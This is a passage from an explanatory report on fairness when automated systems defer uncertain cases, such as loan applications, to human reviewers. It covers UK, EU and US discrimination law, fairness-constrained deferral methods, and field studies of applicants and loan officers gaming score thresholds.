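They consider this legally safer for two reasons. It preserves information, since even a doubtful prediction may help someone reach a better decision. It also keeps everyone in the same process, which would make it harder for a claimant to show a particular disadvantage. If she did show one, the organisation could argue that it had chosen the less restrictive method.

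The second advantage depends on a person deciding every case. If a lender's software approves the cases it is confident about by itself, flagged applicants still join a queue while others get an answer in a minute. Showing the underwriter the prediction for a flagged case might improve the decision, but the car-loan applicant would still go through a different process from the people the software approved, and would still wait three weeks.

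It is still unclear whether flags lead to better decisions. The researchers worry most about cases where the model leans towards approval, but the officer sees the flag and refuses. The invented figures below show how this could create a gap that the model did not have.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Model leans towards approval | 120 | 120 |
| Officer refuses them anyway | 12 | 30 |
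| Model leans towards refusal | 80 | 80 |
| Officer approves them anyway | 20 | 8 |
| Approved in the end | 128 (64%) | 98 (49%) |

If officers had followed the model, they would have approved 60% of each group. Instead, they took the flag as a reason to doubt group B and as leeway to be generous to group A. An audit that recorded only final approvals would find the 15-point gap but not its source, so the lender should log the prediction, the flag and the officer's reason for agreeing or disagreeing.

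Officers might also ignore the flag. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS scores in sentencing if the score was not the only basis for the decision. It also required every report to carry five written warnings. One of them says that some studies have questioned how the tool classifies minority offenders. *Unequal Uncertainty* compares this requirement to selective friction and argues that such warnings are unlikely to make judges sceptical. Judges have few ways to evaluate the tool, and a score they have already seen tends to anchor their judgment.

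The researchers expect flags to work better when reviewers have training and time, and when flags are rare enough to get attention. If flags cause biased refusals, the researchers suggest fuller explanations, more training or a requirement to give written reasons. A lender could test flags before relying on them by randomly assigning uncertain files to be reviewed with the prediction hidden, shown without a flag or shown with one. If it used past cases with known outcomes, it could compare accuracy for each group without affecting anyone's loan.

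### The Home Office's defence of its residence checks

The UK government has publicly made this kind of argument about the EU Settlement Scheme. The Home Office's *Policy equality statement* (2020) considers which groups the automated residence checks might disadvantage. It accepts that leaving Child Benefit and tax credits out of the checks "could put women at a particular disadvantage". It also accepts that time away from work may leave pregnant women and new mothers with fewer records, and that the checks may help disabled people less because fewer of them have jobs (67%, compared with 82% of EEA citizens overall).

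In each case the department calls the disadvantage a proportionate means of achieving the legitimate aim of simplifying applications and reducing paperwork. Its main evidence is that about three-quarters of applicants in testing did not have to submit any documents to prove residence. It also says the disadvantage is smaller because applicants can send utility bills or letters from employers, doctors and schools, and because the checks accommodate maiden names.

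The department stresses that the checks are optional and "can only assist" an applicant. This defends the procedure as a benefit by comparing women with applicants in a scheme that has no checks, but discrimination law compares them with men in the actual scheme. If the checks spared 80% of men and 65% of women from sending documents, women would be better off than with no checks but still worse off than men.

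The three-quarters figure has a similar problem. The Home Office uses it, in almost the same words each time, to justify the effects on older people, women, new mothers and disabled people. The figure is an average for all applicants. It is a good argument for having automated checks, but it can't show that the burden on any of these groups is proportionate, because it doesn't measure how many people in each group had to send documents.

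The department gives a more specific reason for leaving out Child Benefit. Payments can continue after a parent leaves the country, so counting them could give settled status to people who had not lived in the UK continuously. But the department also accepts in the statement that a Child Benefit claim indicates residence when it is first made. Counting only that month, as the checks did with short claims for several other benefits, would have avoided this problem. It would have added only one month to a mother's record. Even so, the test for justification includes whether less discriminatory alternatives exist, and the department doesn't address this one in its defence of the exclusion.

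The statement setting out this reasoning had existed since June 2019, and the information regulator ordered the department to publish it by 26 August 2020, according to the3million's *Points to consider when questioning Kevin Foster MP* (2020). The public did not see it until November 2020, after the department had concluded more than four million applications.

Juverdeanu and Yong reject the justification. They argue that the statement considers characteristics such as sex and pregnancy separately and so overlooks people with several disadvantages at once, particularly migrant women in low-paid or interrupted work. In their view, the department justifies burdening these women by citing the convenience of a majority who were already better off. Their example is the fee for an administrative review, in which the department reconsiders a decision. A woman who wrongly receives pre-settled status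 may be unable to risk the money, and women with gaps in their records are more likely to need the review. The department defended the fee by saying that it should bear the cost only when the original decision was wrong.

Juverdeanu and Yong's argument has two weaknesses as a legal claim. Low income is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act, so a claimant would have to show a disadvantage to women or another protected group, rather than to poorer women specifically. They also concede that nobody can measure the effect on women without better data. They note that the Court of Appeal approved the department's assessment for the purposes of its equality duties, and that a legal challenge to make the department collect more data failed. The public equality duty requires an authority to give equality proper consideration, so meeting it does not prove that the checks were proportionate.

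The missing data weakens the department's case too. Proportionality means weighing the benefit of the checks against the harm to women, and the department never measured the harm. Once a claimant shows a particular disadvantage, the organisation must justify it with evidence. A lender in the same position could not defend its threshold by saying it had never recorded how many women it deferred.

### The same threshold under US and EU law

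Until July 2026, US credit rules applied much the same test as UK law. Under the "effects test" in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a neutral practice could be unlawful if it had a disproportionate effect on a protected group. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less unequal way. American lawyers call this disparate impact, as opposed to disparate treatment, which is intentional.

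The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that test. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July, says that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. A neutral criterion now breaks the regulation only if a lender designed or applied it as a proxy to favour or disadvantage a protected group. A uniform 80% threshold would be lawful under the new rule, however large the gap in deferral rates, unless someone could prove that the lender intended this. Knowing about the gap and leaving the threshold unchanged would probably not be enough.

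Courts may disagree with the CFPB. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls the outcome unclear. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to overturn the rule. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that a second case followed in Massachusetts on 29 October.

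Mortgages also come under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this Act does allow disparate-impact claims. In January 2026, the housing department proposed withdrawing its disparate-impact regulations. According to Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, this would leave the protection in place but make it harder to enforce. A mortgage lender could therefore comply with the CFPB's rule and still lose a case over the same threshold.

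State law may also apply. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong laws. NCLC is an advocacy group whose lawyers are involved in the Massachusetts case. In September, 14 state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other areas (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The same month, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards taking race into account (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender that set a separate threshold for each ethnic group would be taking race into account.

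EU law is closer to UK law, whose test for indirect discrimination developed from EU directives. The 2000 Race Equality Directive and a 2004 directive on sex equality both cover services such as loans. Both prohibit a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

In the *CHEZ* case of 2015, the EU's Court of Justice held that a disadvantage need not be serious or obvious to count. A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district to stop tampering, and the Court left the national court to decide whether the company could have prevented tampering in a less harmful way. A three-week wait for a loan could therefore be enough to make a lender justify its threshold. For age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, the EU's equality directives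 mainly cover employment, so protection in lending depends largely on national law. None of these directives covers sentencing, so a defendant would have to rely on human rights law or national law.

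## Setting the threshold under a fairness requirement

Suppose the lender concludes that it can't justify deferring 30% of group B and only 8% of group A. Before it moves the threshold, it has to choose whether to equalize the groups' deferral rates, their selective accuracy, or the error rates of their final decisions, which count the underwriters' mistakes as well as the model's.

As before, r is 1 when the system defers a case, h is the model's answer, M the underwriter's and Y the right answer. G is the applicant's group. The final decision D is h if the system keeps the case and M if it defers it. The three requirements are then:

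- **Equal deferral rates:** P(r = 1 | G = A) = P(r = 1 | G = B)
- **Equal selective accuracy:** P(h = Y | r = 0, G = A) = P(h = Y | r = 0, G = B)
- **Equal final error:** P(D ≠ Y | G = A) = P(D ≠ Y | G = B)

For a group with deferral rate d, selective accuracy s and an underwriter error rate of m on its deferred cases, the final error rate is

(1 − d)(1 − s) + dm.

If d and s are the same in both groups, the final error rates differ by d times the difference in m. So a lender that defers anyone can satisfy all three requirements only if its underwriters are equally accurate on both groups' deferred cases. Even then it will rarely satisfy all three, because each group has its own accuracy-coverage curve, and the two may not meet at the coverage the lender needs.

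In the running example, the lender can do 1,020 reviews a year. Suppose it knows the right answer for all 10,000 applicants, and its underwriters get 10% of deferred cases wrong in each group.

| Rule | Deferred, A and B | Selective accuracy, A and B | Final error, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 720 (8%) and 300 (30%) | 95.2% and 94.0% | 5.2% and 7.2% |
| Equal deferral rates | 918 (10.2%) and 102 (10.2%) | 95.4% and 90.0% | 5.1% and 10.0% |
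| Equal selective accuracy | 620 (6.9%) and 400 (40%) | 95.0% and 95.0% | 5.3% and 7.0% |

Requiring equal deferral rates widens the gap in final error rates from 2 percentage points to almost 5. Requiring equal selective accuracy raises group B's deferral rate to 40%, and B still ends up with more wrong decisions, because the underwriters are less accurate than the model is on the cases it decides itself.

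None of the three rules equalises final error, and reviewing more of group B would not help. In the last row, the model is wrong on 5% of the B cases it keeps, half the underwriters' error rate, so sending more of these cases to the underwriters would on average add mistakes. The lender could equalise final error by making group A worse off. If the model is wrong on 40% of A's most doubtful cases, leaving about 500 of them unreviewed would raise A's final error to 7%, with no benefit to group B. To equalise final error without harming group A, the lender needs a better model or better reviewers for group B, as well as a different threshold.

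### What happens to the 198 cases

Under equal deferral rates, the model decides 198 group B cases that underwriters used to review, and 198 group A cases take their places in the queue. All 198 people in group B get an answer sooner. Whether it is a better answer depends on who is more accurate on their cases. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives the effect of reviewing a set of cases on overall accuracy as

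(the set's share of all cases) × (reviewer's accuracy on the set − model's accuracy on the set).

Handing the set back to the model has the opposite effect.

Suppose 100 of the 198 are the miscalibrated cases, on which the model is right 90% of the time. Underwriters are right equally often, so these applicants skip the wait with no loss of accuracy. If underwriters were right on only 80% of them, group B would also gain ten correct decisions. The other 98 have missing records. The model gets 38 of those wrong, while underwriters, who can ask for rent receipts, get about ten wrong. Those 28 extra mistakes raise group B's final error from 7.2% to 10.0%. The lender also loses the evidence that underwriters would have gathered on these files, which is the evidence the model lacks.

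Recalibration would return only the first 100 cases to the model. Group B's deferral rate would fall to 20%, and its final error would stay at 7.2%. If the lender used the 100 freed reviews for group A's next most doubtful cases, A's deferral rate would rise to 9.1%, and the gap between the two groups' deferral rates would halve.

Equal deferral rates across one set of groups can also hide differences across another. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that track what school pupils know in maths, with a single threshold meant to defer 20% of predictions. The models deferred 19% to 22% for each gender category, but 15% to 18% for Years 5 to 8 and 22% to 29% for Years 9 to 11, probably because older pupils get harder questions. Equalising the rates by year group would require a separate threshold for each year. The models would then keep some less reliable predictions about older pupils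 and defer some more reliable ones about younger pupils.

### Equalising errors in the final decision

The idea of learning to defer came with a fairness requirement from the start. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, train the system to minimise

average loss of the final decisions + α × ½ (gap in false positive rates + gap in false negative rates).

For a lender, a false positive is a wrongful approval and a false negative is a wrongful refusal. Counting them separately matters because two groups can have the same total error rate while one group's errors are mostly wrongful refusals. The number α sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to narrow the gaps between the groups' error rates of each kind.

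The simplest version leaves an existing model unchanged and sets two thresholds on its score for each group. The system answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and defers the cases in between to a person. Madras and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of thresholds and kept the one with the lowest penalised loss. A more flexible version trains a network whose deferrals can depend on anything in the file. Both versions need past cases for which the right answer, the person's decision and the group are recorded.

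The experiments used real records of defendants and patients, but simulated the human decision-maker with a second neural network that had extra information. When the researchers made this simulated person strongly biased, the system compensated by deferring the two groups at different rates. In another test, they reversed the simulated person's decisions on younger defendants 30% of the time. The system then deferred fewer of those defendants, and the best combinations of the model and the simulated person were more accurate than either alone.

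So if the lender's underwriters wrongly refuse many reliable people in group B, fewer reviews could be fairer to B even where the model is unsure. The lender would struggle to prove this, because it can't check refusals against repayment records. The penalty also doesn't directly control the length of the queue, so a designer has to try different settings until the number of deferrals fits the staff available. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) raise this objection in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*.

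### Choosing each group's deferral rate

Schreuder and Chzhen let the operator set each group's deferral rate directly. They also require the model to give the favourable answer to the same share of each group among the cases it keeps. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train any model that produces a probability.
2. Take a fresh sample of cases from each group. The sample doesn't need right answers, so a lender would not have to wait for anyone to repay.
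3. Solve an optimisation problem that gives each group its own band of probabilities, inside which the system defers.

The system has to know each new applicant's group in order to apply the right band.

The researchers tested this on Adult, a standard dataset of about 48,000 US census records used to predict who earns over $50,000, and on 1,000 German credit records. They deferred between 1% and 20% of cases, with the same target for men and women. On Adult, moderate deferral restored the accuracy lost to the fairness requirement. On the German data, deferring 1% was enough, though the results varied more from run to run.

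The method does not guarantee that deferred cases are decided accurately or fairly. Schreuder and Chzhen assume that people will do this, and warn users not to overlook the assumption. The method also had trouble with models that give many people the same score. With one such model, it missed its target rates on the Adult dataset until the researchers added tiny random numbers to the scores. With this fix, chance may determine which of two identical applicants is referred to an underwriter.

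### Making a score mean the same thing for every group

To stop deferral from lowering a group's selective accuracy, a designer can work on the score instead of the threshold. Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, require that among people with the same score, the same share of each group turns out positive:

P(Y = 1 | score = t, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | score = t, G = B) for every t.

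This condition is called sufficiency. They prove that if the score also matches the true rate in each group, raising the threshold never lowers any group's selective accuracy. This would rule out the drop in accuracy seen for blond men in the celebrity photos. Gaps between groups can remain, although they usually shrink as the better-off group approaches 100% accuracy.

During training, the network condenses each file into a set of features, and a separate predictor for each group learns to guess the answer from them. The network then adjusts the features until the predictor for a person's own group does no better than the predictor for a randomly chosen group. The finished model uses a single predictor for everyone, so it needs group labels only during training.

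On Adult, the researchers simulated scarce data by deleting all but 50 of the high earners of one sex. They measured precision, the share of people labeled positive who are positive. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the gap in precision between the sexes was 0.220 under standard training, 0.116 under group DRO and 0.021 under their method. Their method also lowered average accuracy from 0.931 to 0.887. On chest X-rays, it reduced the gap from 0.064 to 0.031 with no loss of accuracy. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) proves a similar result for models that predict a number.

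The proof assumes the condition holds exactly, but training only approximates it. With 50 examples, nobody could check closely whether a score of 80% really means 80%.

Sufficiency also conflicts with the requirements behind the other methods. *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (2024) notes that if the groups repay at different rates, a model that satisfies sufficiency can't also give both groups favourable answers equally often. In most realistic cases, it also can't have the same false positive and false negative rates for both groups. A lender has to decide which of these requirements it cares about most.

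If equal precision is required after the scores are fixed, the best rule may accept people in one group only if they score *below* some limit, according to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). A lender using such a rule would turn away that group's safest applicants so that the people it approved were no more likely to repay than those it approved in the other group.

### Flagging unfair predictions one at a time

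The methods described so far compare whole groups. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that also checks individual predictions and gives the reviewer the reason for each deferral.

1. The system searches an ordinary classifier's predictions for subgroups at risk. In US income data it found black women aged 30 to 39 in management, for whom the classifier predicted low incomes more often than for other people of that age and occupation.
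2. For each person in such a subgroup, it finds the ten most similar people in a reference group (here, white men) and the ten most similar people outside it. If the share with high incomes differs by more than 30 points, it flags the prediction as unfair.
3. Among predictions without a flag, it keeps the confident ones and defers the rest. It defers confident flagged predictions along with the comparison, and reverses uncertain flagged ones without asking anyone.

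When one model decided 80% of cases and deferred the rest, a plain confidence threshold raised its accuracy on the income data from 78% to 83%. But the gap between white men and black women in how often the model missed a high income was 40 points, wider than with no deferral. The new method reached 80% accuracy and cut the widest gap between groups to 20 points. On reoffending data, the two methods were equally accurate and the fairness gain was smaller.

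The comparisons could help a reviewer. For one black woman whose prediction the system flagged, many of the similar white men had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might let the prediction stand. For another, the men matched her on both, which makes her low prediction hard to defend. However, Lenders and colleagues have not tested whether real reviewers decide better with these explanations.

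The automatic reversals worry me more. They change a person's result partly because of race or sex, in a case where the model is unsure, and nobody looks at the file. A lender using this method should send those cases to an underwriter too, and lower its coverage target to allow for the extra referrals.

### When group membership is unknown

A hospital may not know a patient's ethnicity when a scan arrives. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, use group labels only in training. They train a shared network with a loss that gives more weight to groups on which the network performs unusually badly. They then train a separate classifier for each group. For each new image, a gate selects which classifiers to use and whether to consult a clinician, within a limit on clinicians' workload. Another network combines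 the answers.

On skin, breast and chest images, this system beat eight other methods on both overall performance and a score that also penalises gaps between groups. On that score, it reached 97.2 for skin images, compared with 93.6 for a version of Madras and colleagues' method. For mammograms, the difference was only about one point.

The clinicians were again simulated, in a way that favours cooperation. The benchmark sets their error rate about three points below the AI model's and spreads their mistakes at random within each group, so they don't tend to miss any particular type of tumour. Each test also used only two groups, such as white and non-white patients.

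Such a system can still treat groups differently when it isn't given group labels. When Zhang and colleagues let the AI handle half of the skin images, the gate selected the classifier for the patient's own sex about 70% of the time, although the patient's sex was not an input. A hospital still has to check the results for each group, which requires the labels.

### Small groups, legal limits and a full queue

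Even a lender that settles on equal deferral rates may not be able to deliver them for a small group. For two groups at 95% confidence, Schreuder and Chzhen's guarantee keeps each group's real deferral rate within

√(5.77 ÷ n) + 2 ÷ n

of its target, where n is the number of people from that group in the fresh sample. With 9,000 people from group A, that is 2.6 points. With 1,000 from group B, it is 7.8 points, so a target of 10.2% guarantees only that the real rate lies between about 2% and 18%. Actual misses will usually be smaller, since this is a worst-case limit.

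Groups defined by combinations of characteristics are even smaller. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) sorted the people in the Adult dataset into cells with identical records. They found 37% of non-white people in cells of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. A confidence threshold tends to defer the smallest cells most often. Their alternative gives a small cell the answer that fits the larger groups it belongs to. It defers only when the evidence rules out both answers, as when exactly half of a large cell have high incomes.

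This spares minorities some needless deferrals, but a person in a cell of three gets the answer that suits a wider group, and they may be quite different from that group. The cases that do go to a reviewer are the ambiguous ones, which a person may be no better at deciding than the system.

Several of these methods also need a different threshold for each group, which could be direct discrimination under UK law. *Operationalizing Fairness* (Singh, Kalita and Singh, 2026) argues that US law forbids separate thresholds as well, citing the Civil Rights Act of 1991 for employment tests and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for lending. A court might treat a threshold that determines who reviews a file more leniently than one that determines who gets the loan, but a lender would be unwise to count on that. Yet *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes that a single threshold for all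 groups usually can't satisfy the main fairness criteria. Methods that use group labels only in training at least avoid separate thresholds.

Reviewer capacity may determine the threshold before fairness does. Singh and colleagues calculate one threshold that best balances missed cases, false alarms and gaps between groups, and another at which the number of people selected just fits the places available. The system uses whichever is stricter. Capacity determined the result in over 80% of the configurations they tested, so a modest change in the weight on fairness would have made no difference in those cases. They study who receives scarce help, such as an intensive-care bed, but a review queue has the same problem. If applications rise from 10,000 to 12,000 and the lender can still review only 1,020, its overall deferral rate has to fall from 10.2% to 8.5%, regardless of its fairness policy.

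With a fixed number of reviews, the cheapest policy is to rank cases by expected saving and review from the top until no reviews remain or the next one would not save money. At the earlier costs of £2,000 for a wrong decision and £100 for a review, the expected cost of error on a group B case with missing records is about £780 for the model and £200 for the underwriter, so a review saves about £480. For a miscalibrated case, the expected cost of error is £200 for either, so a review loses £100. The lender could also reserve some reviews for thin files, which would protect many people in group B without using anyone's ethnicity.

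### Collecting more data for the scarce group

Better data could narrow the gap without taking reviews away from anyone. Missing records account for 180 deferrals in group A and 140 in group B. At £100 each, these cost the lender £32,000 a year. If a link to applicants' bank accounts cost £40,000 to build and £5 per check, and resolved three-quarters of these cases, it would save about £22,000 a year and pay for itself in under two years. The gap due to missing records would fall from 12 points to 3, and 240 people would avoid a wait.

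More past cases from group B would cost more to obtain. If the lender approved 500 people it would normally refuse and 20% defaulted, it would lose £200,000 and leave 100 people with a bad debt. Before doing this, the lender should check whether more cases would help by training the model on 250, then 500, then 1,000 of the group B cases it already has. If the group's deferral rate is still falling at 1,000, more data will probably reduce it further. If the rate stops falling at 500, the lender should spend the money on a new kind of information instead.

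Data without right answers is easier to collect, and Schreuder and Chzhen recommend using equal amounts from each group to set the deferral bands. But group B supplies only 1,000 applications a year. Matching group A's 9,000 would take nine years, and the earliest applications would be badly out of date by then.

The people the lender is trying to help lose the most privacy. Bank statements can reveal medical treatment, religious donations or a separation. If only applicants with thin files have to share them, group B gives up privacy that group A keeps, which replaces an inequality in waiting times with one in privacy. People in very small cells are also the easiest to identify if the data leaks. Most of the methods above also require data on ethnicity or sex, at least in training, which some applicants will not want to give a lender.

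The lender can reduce these burdens by asking for a single fact, such as twelve months of rent paid on time, and deleting the statement once it has confirmed that fact. It can also let applicants choose between linking an account and waiting for an underwriter, though this is a real choice only if the underwriter is reasonably quick.

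## Finding out whether applicants or staff push cases across the line

Suppose a lender's software approves a loan when it estimates at least an 80% chance of repayment and sends the rest to an underwriter. An applicant who scores 79% might reach 80% by leaving a credit card off the form, and would then get the money that afternoon instead of in three weeks. This is gaming, which means changing the information a system receives, or the label on a case, to alter where the case is sent without changing the facts that should decide it. Paying off the card could raise the score just as much, but that isn't gaming, because the applicant really would owe less.

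### Why people move across a threshold

The standard model of this behaviour is strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, introduce it with an example about school admissions. The number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, so a school might use it to choose pupils. Parents who knew this could fill the attic with unread books, which would raise the count without making the child a better student.

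In the model, the organisation publishes a rule f that gives each person +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Someone with features x can then present features y instead, at a cost of c(x, y), and chooses y to maximise

f(y) − c(x, y).

Being accepted rather than rejected raises the first term by 2, so a rejected person changes x only if some acceptable y has a cost below 2. In the model, the organisation's decision is correct if it is the right answer for the original x, so every change counts as cosmetic.

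Hardt and colleagues show how to find a near-optimal rule for some kinds of costs of gaming, but prove that the problem is computationally hard for costs in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is hard to find even a rule that no small change would improve. A lender therefore can't count on calculating in advance a threshold that allows for all gaming, and has to measure how people respond.

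### The incentive when a person decides some cases

A system that can refuse a case, approve it or defer it to a person has two thresholds, one between refusal and review and another between review and approval. This calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose automatic approval is worth 1 to the applicant and automatic refusal is worth 0. Review by a person is then worth q, the chance that the reviewer approves.

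An applicant then gains q by moving from refusal to review, and 1 − q by moving from review to automatic approval. Suppose that shifting a score by a distance d takes effort d², so small changes take little effort and large ones take much more. An applicant will move as long as d² is less than the gain, so they will shift their score by up to the square root of the gain. If q is 0.8, they will shift it by up to 0.89 to get into review, but only up to 0.45 to get from review to automatic approval.

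Waiting for a reviewer also lowers the value of review by k, so the gain from entering review falls to q − k and the gain from avoiding it rises to 1 − q + k.

| Chance that the reviewer approves (q) | Cost of waiting (k) | Furthest move from refusal into review | Furthest move from review to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
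| 0.2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

With q at 0.8, avoiding review becomes the stronger incentive once the loss from waiting exceeds 0.3. A reviewer would probably refuse the person in the last row, perhaps because of debts that a careful underwriter would find. That person has the most to gain from avoiding review, so the cases that people push out of review may be the ones that need it most.

Groups can also have different incentives to avoid review. In the earlier example, underwriters approved 70% of the group A applicants they decided and 60% of those in group B. Being approved automatically instead of reviewed would therefore raise an applicant's chance of approval by an average of 30 percentage points in group A and 40 in group B. Group B applicants would also avoid a longer wait. If an audit then found more gaming in group B, the lender's own review process would be part of the cause.

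When the range of scores that leads to review is narrow, some people will raise their scores past it. Suppose the range is 0.3 wide, q is 0.8 and there is no wait. Someone 0.1 below the range would have a net gain of 0.79 from entering review and 0.84 from going straight to automatic approval. An auditor who looked only at who moved into review would miss the people who skipped it.

In *When In Doubt, Abstain*, Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) also use a squared-distance cost but assume that a deferred applicant gets nothing. This sets q to zero, so nobody has a reason to seek review, which helps explain their finding that deferral can deter manipulation. The assumption suits a spam filter better than a bank whose reviewers approve most of the cases they receive.

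Staff may have a stronger incentive than applicants to push cases across the line. An employee who earns a bonus on each loan gains from every approval and can change a figure with a few keystrokes. Someone who enters hundreds of applications also learns which figures affect the result.

### Loan officers at a bank with an automatic cut-off

The best field evidence on staff comes from *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013), which covers 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. A loan officer typed in the applicant's details, and software returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The software refused any loan rated worse than a cut-off. The officer could not overrule a refusal, but could change the details and ask for a new rating. Officers made 442,255 scoring attempts, an average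 of 1.83 per application.

Officers earned a bonus of up to 25% of salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms. Later defaults did not reduce it. The bank also ranked officers against each other at least weekly. It checked a random sample of files afterwards, but its official records kept only the last attempt. Most officers didn't know that one risk-management system stored every attempt.

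The bank was worried about the economy, so on 1 January 2009 it tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11, but it did not lower officers' sales targets. Applications with a first rating of 12, 13 or 14 would have passed before but now failed.

| First rating | Average attempts with the cut-off at 14 | Average attempts with the cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 (pass) | 1.93 (pass) |
| 12 | 1.93 (pass) | 2.76 (fail) |
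| 14 | 2.09 (pass) | 2.58 (fail) |
| 15 | 3.23 (fail) | 2.73 (fail) |

Under the old rule, attempts jumped from 2.09 at a rating of 14 to 3.23 at 15. Under the new rule, they jumped from 1.93 at 11 to 2.76 at 12. Officers also made fewer attempts at 15 than before, probably because those applications were now too far from passing.

One application from May 2009 shows how an officer could change the recorded figures between attempts. The customer wanted to borrow €4,000, and a monthly income of €1,900 and debts of €23,000 produced a failing rating of 12. Eleven minutes later the officer raised the recorded income to €1,950, but the rating stayed at 12. The officer then lowered the debts to €10,000, which improved the rating to 11, enough to pass. The officer next entered debts of €19,000, and the application failed again, so the officer changed them back to €10,000 and booked the loan. The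 last four attempts took less than two minutes.

About 16% of the applications that failed at first had passed by the last attempt. Almost all the improvement came from the part of the rating based on income, costs, assets and debts, which the officer typed in. The parts based on an outside credit agency's score and on the customer's history with the bank hardly changed.

#### Were the officers correcting mistakes?

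The jump in attempts doesn't prove that officers cheated, because a refusal also gives honest officers a good reason to check the form for typing errors. They too would make more attempts just past the cut-off, and the jump would move when the cut-off did. Berg and colleagues therefore compared default rates. If the changes were honest corrections, loans with the same final rating should default equally often, however many attempts they took.

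Loans that ended on the cut-off rating after more than two attempts defaulted more often than those that took one or two. When the cut-off was 14, 12.1% of loans rated 14 after more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.1% of those that took one or two. When the cut-off was 11, the rates for loans rated 11 were 10.1% and 7.8%. Before the cut-off changed to 11, when a rating of 11 was well within the passing range, the gap at 11 was only about one percentage point and could have been chance.

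Selective checking could explain some of this without anyone lying. If an application understates both the customer's income and debts, an officer might correct the income and stop as soon as the loan passes. The officer has entered nothing false, but the rating is now too favourable. Other results fit deliberate manipulation better. Loans defaulted more often when the attempts came in quick succession, and when officers had reduced debts or costs, which they could do by leaving something out. Raising income or assets, which required documents, did not predict default.

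The published version, Berg, Puri and Rocholl's *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), concludes that manipulation was widespread among officers. Low performers did more of it towards the end of the year. The researchers estimate that the incentives lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

### What carries over to deferral

The cut-off at this bank separated automatic refusal from possible approval. Crossing it didn't send the file to a reviewer, so the study can't show how many officers would alter a file just to avoid or obtain a colleague's review. At a deferral threshold, officers might still get the loan approved without cheating, so they would have less reason to cheat. But their method would work just as well there, because anyone who can edit a file and immediately see the new result can search for a figure that changes whether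 the file goes to a reviewer.

Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied a threshold that did send cases to a person. At a large European bank, loan officers could approve safer mortgages themselves but had to send riskier ones to a risk manager, who earned no bonus for lending. Of 76,372 applications, 8,512 (11%) needed this review. The risk managers approved about 80% of them (so q was near 0.8), usually within a day or two.

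Berg compared the first figures that officers entered with the final ones. Near the threshold, a first rating on the review side raised the chance of ending up in review by about 90 percentage points, according to Berg's slides. The figure would have been 100 if no application had changed sides, so some did, but it doesn't show how many of those changes were honest. The changes made little difference to the main result that review lowered defaults. The estimated reduction was 3.3 percentage points using the final ratings and 2.9 using the first ones.

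Staff can also respond to review without changing where a case is sent. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examined 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. Loan officers proposed higher ratings when a credit officer had to approve them, and the credit officers partly reversed the increase. More experienced loan officers inflated the parts of the rating that were hardest to check. A reviewer who expects inflation may also mark down an accurate rating, which could hurt the clients of an honest loan officer. A bank should therefore keep both the proposed and the approved rating.

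### Allegations against American mortgage lenders

Prosecutors in the US have accused lenders of changing data to avoid manual review. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures many American mortgages, and a government scorecard helps determine how lenders process them. The US housing department (HUD) says on its *TOTAL Scorecard* page that an "Accept" result normally means the FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review. A "Refer" result sends the application to an underwriter. HUD has reminded lenders that they must change some "Accept" results to "Refer" by hand, so staff could also avoid review by not making the change.

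The law firm Orrick (2014) describes a complaint alleging that one lender's underwriters repeatedly entered made-up figures to find the lowest ones that would produce an acceptance. Loan officers at the European bank carried out the same kind of search, but here passing the threshold meant avoiding review by a person.

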